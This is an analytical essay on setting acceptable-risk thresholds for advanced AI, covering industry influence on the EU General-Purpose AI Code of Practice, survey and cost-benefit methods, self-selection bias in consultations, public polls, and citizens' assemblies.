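Participants did not get a full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. This is a practical version of Olson's problem, because many small groups had only one or two people following the entire process and couldn't share the work with groups they couldn't find.

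The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the drafts, in which the chairs list the provider workshops as a separate part of the process. A better defence would have been that the drafters needed to know whether companies could carry out the measures, which would justify separate meetings but not the missing minutes.

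In a statement released with the final text, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They said it had required "difficult trade-offs", but not which ones they had made or for whom. They also called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

The investigation also examined the consultants who supported the AI Office, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. They organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner and won a Microsoft award at the end of 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model developers. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business,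 Google, Meta and Microsoft.

These ties matter because someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice. But the investigators did not report that the consultants had slanted any summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they interviewed, said the ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. In June 2025, the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

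Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a second criticism, about the last stage of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a policy group that wants strong rules for these models. If they are right, the other participants had no chance to answer the companies' final requests. The public drafts can't show whether they are right, because the chairs published nothing between March and July.

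According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups praised the drafting process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence made the process look more legitimate.

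### Signatures as leverage

A voluntary code has little effect if the main developers refuse to sign it, and those developers knew this. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was finished, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

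Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, because it could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures. That would make the code's measures the official way of judging whether a developer complied with the Act. Developers that wanted to sell in Europe would then have to meet the same standard whether they had signed or not.

The US government also pressed the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act. Its mission to the EU made the request in a letter that criticized the code as excessively burdensome, Bloomberg reported at the end of April 2025. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. The final code still came out, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply on schedule that August, though the letter may have made officials more willing to compromise on details.

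EU officials were already leaning towards lighter rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a wider shift in EU policy towards cutting red tape and catching up with competitors. In February, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Officials might therefore have weakened the drafts with little prompting from companies, much as the White House did with its AI Action Plan.

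Most of the leading American developers signed the code. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and Elon Musk's xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, the French developer Mistral had also committed to signing by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused.

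These decisions suggest that the companies objected more to other parts of the code than to the risk thresholds. xAI accepted the chapter that contains the thresholds and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. An insider at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Developers may have fought less hard over thresholds because the code let them set their own.

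### How much to attribute to developers

Developers clearly had better access, and they probably helped get discrimination off the fixed list. They may also have led the drafters to drop the performance indicators and relax the rules on near misses. In each case, the drafters' change was close to a request in an earlier company or industry paper. But the known papers are a small sample of more than a thousand submissions, and other participants may have asked for the same things.

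Lobbying on the drafts is a much weaker explanation for the rule that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, because the chairs had already put that rule in the first draft. Under that draft, each company would sort risks into tiers and write its own conditions for stopping. Developers could still have influenced the rule earlier. At Seoul, companies had promised to set their own thresholds, and the code's safety framework resembles documents several of them had already published. The opening consultation or private meetings might also have contributed. The Act may have encouraged this approach too, because it makes providers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks from their models.

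Researchers and safety groups could also claim credit for much of the final chapter. It kept external evaluation, loss of control stayed on the list of risks throughout, and a developer must withhold a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The chapter uses capability tiers, with risk estimates as an optional extra, which is close to the practical approach Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended. But developers were already doing something similar, so both sides could have asked for it.

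Neither side's success shows how much risk Europeans would accept, because participants commented on procedures and wording, and the final limits are in documents that companies write later. The code mentions surveys and community consultations as ways for a developer to study how its model affects people, but it doesn't require the developer to ask those people where the limit should be.

### The compute threshold

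Participants in the drafting could not change the threshold that determines who has to follow the safety chapter, because the EU's legislators had already set it at 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act.

The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In March 2025, they thought information from the AI Office supported this. By July they were less confident, and in their statement accompanying the final text they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

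The chairs argued that because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that the definition was not meant for. They suggested that the Commission could update the threshold, add others based on capabilities, or give developers a quick way to argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. It could also announce that it would enforce the rules only for risks at the frontier. Any of these would spare some developers the cost of complying with the safety chapter, which smaller companies would welcome.

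Raising the number also has a drawback. If a frontier model in 2025 could help someone build a weapon, a model with the same abilities will be just as helpful in 2027, even if better ones exist. Whether it still needs the same precautions depends partly on how well society has prepared and how much risk people will accept.

The Commission consulted on guidelines for general-purpose AI in the spring of 2025, which gave outsiders a chance to comment on how it would apply the threshold. The chairs had expected the guidelines to clarify which developers the rules cover. In late 2026 the threshold in the Act is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have held a public consultation on replacing it.

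The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with input from stakeholders and independent experts, and making emergency updates in rare cases. By the first review, the AI Office should know more about how companies set their limits, because it receives their frameworks without redactions. The public sees only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act's rules for these models are enforceable from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

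## Can a consultation measure how much risk people will accept?

No consultation on AI thresholds appears to have produced a figure for the risk the public would accept. The OECD didn't ask for one, and the EU's code left the figure to developers. Asking could still produce a badly wrong answer, because the people who reply may be far more or less cautious than the people who don't. Surveys of representative samples largely avoid that problem, but their results depend heavily on how the question describes the risk and what people would gain by taking it.

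### Four ways to find an acceptable level

One method, known as revealed preference, is to look at the risks people already take. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, hunting and flying with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on them or how much they added to incomes. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. Regulators have reasoned similarly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which Koessler and colleagues cite, looked at the risks people run when they drive.

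But behaviour reveals a preference only if people know the risk and have a real alternative. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road because there is no bus hasn't shown that the road is safe enough. With AI, people also face the risk that a stranger will use a chatbot's model to make a weapon, whether or not they use the chatbot themselves, so their using it doesn't show how much they mind that risk.

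The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues did in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They had 76 members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, vaccinations and motorcycles. Participants also said how much safer each one would need to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could acceptably become. They thought the current risk was too high for most items, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept existing risks. Like Starr, though, the researchers found that people would accept more risk from things they considered beneficial or had chosen.

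The main objection to these expressed preferences is that they may not be stable. Few people have an opinion on whether a one-in-a-million risk is tolerable until a researcher asks. They may also ask for much greater safety in a questionnaire than they would pay for, since answering doesn't commit them to paying.

Regulators more often borrow a limit from another industry or country, and many have settled on the same figure for individuals, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. The weakness of borrowing is that a limit reflects the benefits and dangers of the activity it was written for, and may make no sense elsewhere. Dutch nuclear regulators, for example, use this rule:

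maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people = 10^-5 / N²

An accident that kills ten people may have a yearly probability of up to 10^-5, or one in 100,000. For one that kills 1,000 people, the limit is 10^-9. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths because the regulators wanted to be especially careful about large accidents. For an event that killed all eight billion people on Earth, the same formula would give a limit of about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year. Nobody could show that an AI model, or anything else, met that limit.

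In the simplest form of cost-benefit analysis, a regulator allows an activity if its benefit B is greater than the probability of disaster P multiplied by the loss L, so the highest acceptable probability is B / L. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The limit would be one in 1,000 a year. If lives lost made up nearly all of the loss and the regulator valued them ten times as highly, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

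Cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on putting a price on human lives, and usually on future generations too. People disagree about these prices as much as they do about the limit. The analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless suspect that it may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

### What researchers propose for AI

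Koessler and colleagues would start by deciding which harms a threshold covers. US regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. A consultation must be equally clear about which harms each question covers. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk from AI-assisted bioweapons might accept three in a million from bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control combined. An official who confused the two answers would wrongly conclude that the person was inconsistent.

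Koessler and colleagues note that many industries set two limits to take account of the cost of safety measures. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a wider margin of safety for severe or irreversible harms.

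They would not decide releases automatically from risk estimates, because the estimates are too unreliable. Instead, a developer whose model exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about basing thresholds on estimated risk. They warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give "a very broad plausible range" and no clear line. They want companies, academics, civil society and governments to work out "good, not perfect" thresholds together, with generous safety margins.

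Raman and colleagues held such discussions about their own paper, at a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop that December. Their first draft defined intolerable risks by what malicious users could do with a model's capabilities. In response to the feedback, they added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. The final paper still gives no definitive figures for the acceptable likelihood of a harm. Koessler and colleagues also leave the number open, so both groups advise officials on how to prepare the question of acceptable risk but leave the decision to someone else.

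### Why written replies are a poor measure

Self-selection can badly distort replies about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject, before hearing the speakers, gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The two groups differed in other ways and answered more than two years apart, but an official who consulted only the attendees could not have known how unusual they were.

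The bias could also go the other way if developers and companies that build products on their models sent most of the replies. Collecting more replies doesn't remove the bias. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people can usually estimate the share who hold a view to within about three percentage points, but an estimate from 10,000 volunteers can be off by any amount.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't help if officials misunderstood the answers. Suppose two people write to oppose the release of a model. The first would accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster but thinks this model poses a one-in-100 chance. The second would accept only one in ten million and thinks the model poses one in a million. Both ask for the same thing, yet the first would accept 1,000 times more risk. If tests proved that the true risk was one in 100,000, the first should drop the objection and the second should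 object more strongly. An official setting a limit needs to know how much risk each writer would accept, but the letters show only that each thinks the model exceeds that amount.

This confusion is likely in practice because beliefs about AI's dangers vary so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Even if Yampolskiy wanted a ban and LeCun wanted no rules, they might agree on how much risk is acceptable.

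Researchers can ask people separately how likely they think a development is and how much they dislike it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate possible developments over the next ten years on several scales from −100% to +100%. They disliked the idea of AI making political decisions (−50.2%) almost as much as the idea of AI supervising their private lives (−50.6%), but they thought the first was fairly unlikely (−17.0%) and the second likely (55.6%). A consultation that only asked people what worried them might have received many more comments about privacy.

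*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a study closer to what is needed to set a threshold. Respondents read about a possible use of generative AI in legal disputes, then rated how severe and how plausible the risks were and whether they would accept the use. They also explained how they had weighed the risks against the benefits. Their answers can therefore identify people who consider a risk serious but worth taking. However, the ratings were on a scale of 1 to 5, which officials could not convert into probabilities.

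Support for AI also varies with people's general willingness to take risks. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents rated that willingness from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI should be developed further, so the most and least willing were about two points apart. Other differences between bold and cautious people, such as age or income, may explain some of that gap. Still, if cautious people were also less likely to answer consultations, the replies would make the public look more tolerant of risk than it is.

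A consultation could reduce the confusion by giving everyone the same facts and asking for a number. It might describe a specific disaster, its death toll and the model's expected benefits, then ask for the highest yearly probability of the disaster that the respondent would accept. Small changes to such a question can affect even specialists' answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, each respondent was asked one of three similar questions about extinction or disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share who gave a probability above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version. The versions did differ in meaning, since one covered only the next 100 years and another only a loss of control. But members of the public who rarely deal in probabilities would probably be at least as sensitive to such changes.

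### Twenty replies and a population

An invented example shows how much self-selection can distort the results even when the question is clear. A regulator asks for the highest acceptable yearly probability of an AI disaster and gets 20 replies. Twelve people say 10^-4 (one in 10,000), five say 10^-6 (one in a million) and three say 10^-7 (one in ten million). The median is 10^-4, because the tenth and eleventh replies in order of size are both 10^-4.

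In the whole population, however, only 10% of people would accept 10^-4, while 50% would accept 10^-6 and 40% would accept 10^-7. The public's median is therefore 10^-6, which is 100 times stricter than the median of the replies, even though every respondent understood the question and answered honestly.

The regulator also has to choose how to combine the answers:

| Method | The 20 replies | The whole population |
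|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary mean | About 1 in 16,600 | About 1 in 95,000 |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 89,000 | About 1 in 1,600,000 |

The ordinary mean for the population is (0.1 × 10^-4) + (0.5 × 10^-6) + (0.4 × 10^-7), or about 1.05 × 10^-5, which is more than ten times the median. Nearly 95% of the total comes from the most tolerant tenth of the population, because 10^-4 is so much larger than the other two numbers. The geometric mean averages the exponents instead, giving (0.1 × −4) + (0.5 × −6) + (0.4 × −7) = −6.2, or a risk of about 6.3 × 10^-7. The geometric mean treats the step from 10^-4 to 10^-5 as equal to the step from 10^-6 to 10^-7.

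None of the three is simply the correct one. The median has a democratic justification, because no other threshold could beat it in a majority vote if everyone prefers a threshold closer to their own. It is also hard to manipulate. Suppose one of the 12 tolerant respondents worked for a developer and answered one in ten instead of one in 10,000. The ordinary mean of the 20 replies would rise more than 80-fold, while the median would stay the same. But the median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If the 40% at the strict end changed their answer from one in ten million to one in ten billion, the median would not change.

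The geometric mean responds to such changes, but a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. Many opponents of advanced AI might give that answer, and if the regulator leaves zeros out, it excludes the views of the most cautious people.

The same problem appears in real data on beliefs about AI. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The mean made the group seem more alarmed, whereas a few very high answers to a question about risk tolerance make a group seem more relaxed.

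Weighting can correct some of the bias. If young men sent half the replies but make up a tenth of the population, a statistician can give each of their replies less weight. This works only if the young men who replied think like the ones who didn't. In the invented example, the regulator would need to count each of the 12 tolerant replies as one-sixth of a reply, but it couldn't know that without already knowing the public's views.

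### What surveys have found

The most direct attempt to find out how much AI risk people would tolerate is a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. AcademicJobs' *Unveiling Australia's AI Safety Gap* describes the survey as nationally representative. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

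These answers imply very different limits, though they all look cautious. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million. If half of Australians would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk, up to half might accept one, and that is 300,000 times the flight risk. The comparison is rough, because a passenger's risk of dying on one flight is not the same as a society's risk of catastrophe. Much of the difference probably comes from the benefits. The 1% question included an enormous reward, but the aviation question included no benefit from accepting more risk, so it is unsurprising that nearly everyone chose the familiar high standard.

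It is also unclear what an aviation standard would mean for AI. Noetel translates it into about 150 deaths a year, but the actual number varies widely. AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025) reports 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. A larger problem is that AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If a billion people each used AI once a day, with a one-in-30-million chance of death each time, about 33 people would die every day, or 12,000 a year. The same standard could therefore allow either 150 or 12,000 deaths a year, depending on whether it applies to the industry or to each use.

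The 1% figure also needs a time period. Spread evenly over 75 years, it comes to about one in 7,500 a year. If people had a single year in mind, they were considering a yearly risk 75 times as high.

Another Australian poll shows why asking people whether AI is dangerous can't replace asking how much risk they will accept. The polling company Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 adults by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". In total, 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. The share was 32% among people aged 25 to 34 and 21% among those over 65. Those who didn't say yes aren't necessarily relaxed about AI, because someone can doubt that extinction is likely and still refuse to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe.

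In the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI development, and public concern was high by the autumn of 2026. A poll commissioned by Politico surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, soon after people in the industry had issued public warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the main results. Politico's pollsters also asked whether Americans would let other countries get ahead in AI for the sake of safety, and the figures for that question come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency and needs to be treated with caution, though its other figures from the poll agree with The Express Tribune's. Two more national polls followed, one by Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and one by the Associated Press and the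 research centre NORC (described in Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

| Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? (Quinnipiac) | Support: 86% | Oppose: 9% |
| How fast is AI developing? (AP-NORC) | Too fast: 64% | About right: 27%; too slow: 8% |
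| Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits? (Politico) | Pause: 48% | Continue: 31% |
| Fall behind other countries for safety, or accept the risk in order to lead? (Politico) | Fall behind: 43% | Accept the risk: 37% |

In polls taken within about a month of each other, the cautious side's share ranged from 43% to 86%. Support was lowest when the question mentioned a definite downside, such as losing the lead to other countries. The pollsters used different methods, so the wording may not explain the whole range, but the two Politico questions went to the same people. A campaign group quoting the first row and a developer quoting the last would both be reporting the public's view accurately.

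American respondents were not asked for a probability in any of the questions, so their answers don't show whether a person who wants a pause would accept a one-in-1,000 risk or none at all. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. But Harris voters were more likely to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (70% against 60%), so they may be less tolerant of risk, or equally tolerant and more worried.

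Comparing countries is harder still, because the Australian and American researchers asked different questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. It reports a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, in which people chose between packages that differed in several features at once. The features included whether regulation put innovation or public safety first and whether governments or companies were in charge. A respondent who wants both safety and innovation has to give up some of one to get the other, which is closer to the choice a regulator faces than a question about safety alone. To produce a threshold, though, researchers would have to include probabilities among the features, and respondents would have to understand the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

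### One threshold for people in different positions

Even if a government knew exactly how much risk each citizen would accept, it would still need to turn millions of different answers into a rule. For some AI risks, that rule must be a single threshold, because a developer cannot expose only the people who accept the risk. If a released model helps someone start a pandemic, people who opposed the release will face the same virus as people who supported it. Societies already have common limits for dams, chemical plants and drinking water, and few people regard those limits as illegitimate just because their neighbours would have chosen different ones.

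A common threshold can also protect people with little power. If each country or community negotiated its own level of safety, poor ones might accept more danger in return for investment, as they sometimes do with polluting industries. And a developer could release an AI system first wherever the limit was loosest, even though the harm might spread everywhere.

One argument against a single threshold is that some people are exposed to more risk than others. Suppose an AI system used in hospitals gives the average person a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death, which meets a common standard. If one-tenth of the population bears all the risk, for example because only they have a condition that the system misdiagnoses, their chance of death is one in 100,000, ten times the standard. Other industries deal with this by using several limits. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators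 have one for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles, and that oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

The benefits are also uneven. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may have little to gain from a faster release. Most people in the Australian survey would wait ten years for a safer technology. A healthy 30-year-old can easily wait that long, but an 85-year-old who hopes for a new treatment probably can't. Neither is mistaken about the risk. A threshold based on the majority's answer would give the older person's loss no extra weight, however large it was.

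Starr's finding about voluntary risks suggests that consent matters as much as the size of the risk. People accept far more danger when they climb mountains than when a company imposes it on them. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible basis for accepting a risk, alongside numerical limits. Consent works well for surgery because a doctor can ask the patient, but no AI developer can ask eight billion people. Requiring everyone's agreement would also let one person who answered "zero" block any new model.

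In the invented population, a limit of 10^-6 matches the median but exposes 40% of people to ten times the risk they would accept. A limit of 10^-7 would satisfy all of them but would delay or rule out models that the other 60% consider safe enough. People can die as a result, since a model kept off the market can't help to develop drugs. Those people didn't consent to the stricter limit either, which weakens the argument that the most cautious should always prevail.

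These objections have less force when officials can treat different groups differently. They can limit the use of a hospital system for the patients it misdiagnoses, or let adults opt in to an experimental service that could harm only themselves. They can't do this for a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so the two-limit arrangement from the nuclear industry may be the best compromise in those cases. With the invented figures, a government could forbid any model with a risk above 10^-4, which nobody would accept, and allow any with a risk below 10^-7, which everybody would accept. In between, it could require developers to keep reducing the risk and to show who would benefit from a release. To set the two limits, it would need to know how tolerance varies across the whole population, not just the average.

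## Which consultation designs bring in people who are usually absent?

To learn how cautious the whole population is, a regulator has to choose whom to ask, and usually pay them for their time, rather than wait for people to write in. Other remedies help poorly funded groups make their case, or make it harder for officials to favour well-funded ones. Governments have tried most of these approaches, but rarely on AI and apparently never to set a threshold.

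### Random selection

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite people at random and select a mixed group from those who accept. The members hear from experts over several days and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, also starts with a random sample but records each person's opinion separately. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a process in which participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. The poll suits thresholds better because the regulator can see how widely the answers vary, which an assembly's agreed text can hide.

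South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to help decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). A majority chose to resume construction, and the government did. The panel had to weigh a large benefit against a small chance of disaster. A panel setting an AI risk threshold would face a similar trade-off, although choosing a probability is harder than making a yes-or-no decision.

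Organisers have held several such events on AI, along with some open to anyone:

| Event | Participants | Recruitment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | 40 | Random selection | AI that uses health records, faces, search history and administrative data |
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | Random selection | How to govern AI |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 from across the US, 52 from Colorado | Deliberative poll | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
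| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | Representative samples of the US and India | AI agents |
| Engaged California, from May 2026 | Varied | Open to every resident | Priorities for AI policy |

The American assembly's members came from 21 states, met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that by the end nearly all of them felt informed enough to explain to someone what AI is and does. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Zhang's team ran the assembly, and members may have felt more informed than they were. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in another deliberation learned some facts about AI but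 still struggled with technical points such as why models make things up.

Deliberation changes some opinions more than others. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a session on AI run through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese forum for public discussion of policy. Participants discussed five statements that had divided people online. Only 30% changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and the group stayed almost as polarised on it as before. A regulator should therefore expect a panel to disagree about acceptable risk even after hearing the evidence. Organisers need a control group to tell whether deliberation caused a change. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared its participants with 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans.

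### Problems that random selection leaves

Random invitations reduce self-selection without removing it. The EPFL AI Center reports that the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses for the Swiss assembly, and 40 people took part. Those who decline may be busier than those who accept, or more suspicious of experts. Organisers can balance a panel by age and sex, but they can't balance it by risk tolerance unless they measure that too. One remedy would be to ask everyone invited a short question about risk, including those who decline.

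Using AI to run the sessions could make the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to take part when told that AI would be involved, and expected a lower-quality discussion. The difference was due to their attitudes to AI. A consultation on AI thresholds with an AI moderator might therefore lose many of the people most worried about AI. Replacing the participants with AI is no better. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested language models on the Korean poll, giving them the records of real survey respondents. The models reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

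Small panels also give imprecise estimates of public opinion. If half the public would accept a given risk, a random sample of 40 people would usually put the share somewhere between 35% and 65%. With 202 people, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. A small panel can also leave out a minority view almost entirely. If 10% of the public hold a view, a panel of 40 has an 8% chance of including no more than one person who holds it.

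The organiser's choice of questions can matter more than who is in the sample. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that participants in deliberative polls choose from a fixed set of options that someone else has written. For example, if the strictest risk threshold offered is one in a million, participants cannot ask for one in a billion.

The Industry-Wide Forum shows how sponsors can narrow the agenda. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held it with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users had to approve the final action. This result is useful because it connects a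 level of risk to a safeguard, as a capability threshold does. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions, how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, and neither covers whether companies should release agents at all. Afterwards, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus areas.

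Governments can also ignore a panel. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), California's governor said residents' recommendations would help to guide policy, which commits the state to very little. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar proposal for a permanent one in Britain. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of both developers and governments. They argue that outside evaluators can't reassure a developer's rivals while the developer defines its own risk thresholds. Independence would make the assembly more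 credible, but no government would have to follow its recommendations.

### Are thresholds too technical for lay people?

Several experts in the OECD survey worried that the public lacks the knowledge to contribute much. They are right about part of the work. Even after a few days of briefings, a randomly selected teacher can't judge whether a test would detect that a model can help design a pathogen.

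Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly can set limits on their powers beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials stayed within them.

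A regulator setting a threshold could put the value judgement to the public by asking what should happen if experts estimated the yearly chance of a given disaster at one in 1,000, one in 100,000 or one in ten million. Participants would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous. They could also decide which harms to count, how long a delay to accept, and whether to give more weight to people who are especially exposed. Experts would then work out which capabilities correspond to the chosen limit.

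Small probabilities are hard to picture, so the briefing materials would need to express them in several ways. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 comes to about 0.8% over an 80-year life, and one in a million to about 0.008%. Someone might accept the one-in-10,000 risk as a yearly figure but refuse it as a lifetime figure. The organisers should show both figures and check whether each participant gives the same answer to both.

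This division of labour is imperfect, because experts' estimates of risk also involve value judgements. But those judgements don't become technical when the public is left out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) complains that AI technologists are trying to set society's risk tolerance themselves, without democratic deliberation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 0% for consulting on its risk tolerance, because it found no sign that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

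### Paying groups to take part

Consumer groups and small charities often know what they want to say but can't afford the lawyers and analysts to say it well. California has paid such groups for decades through its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates energy and other utility companies. Under CPUC's *II. Requirements for Awards of Compensation*, a utility pays the reasonable costs of a group representing households or small businesses if the group has made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's proceedings. The utility may then raise its prices to recover the money, so customers pay for their own representation and none of them can leave the others to pay. This avoids Olson's problem of collective action more directly than an appeal for donations.

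Utilities complained about the scheme for years, according to Broder's *Auditor gives high marks to PUC consumer support program disliked by utilities*. Legislators ordered an audit after claims that some groups were receiving too much. The California State Auditor (2013) found administrative weaknesses but concluded that the commission's payments were generally lawful. The audit examined payments, so it can't show whether the groups' work led to better decisions.

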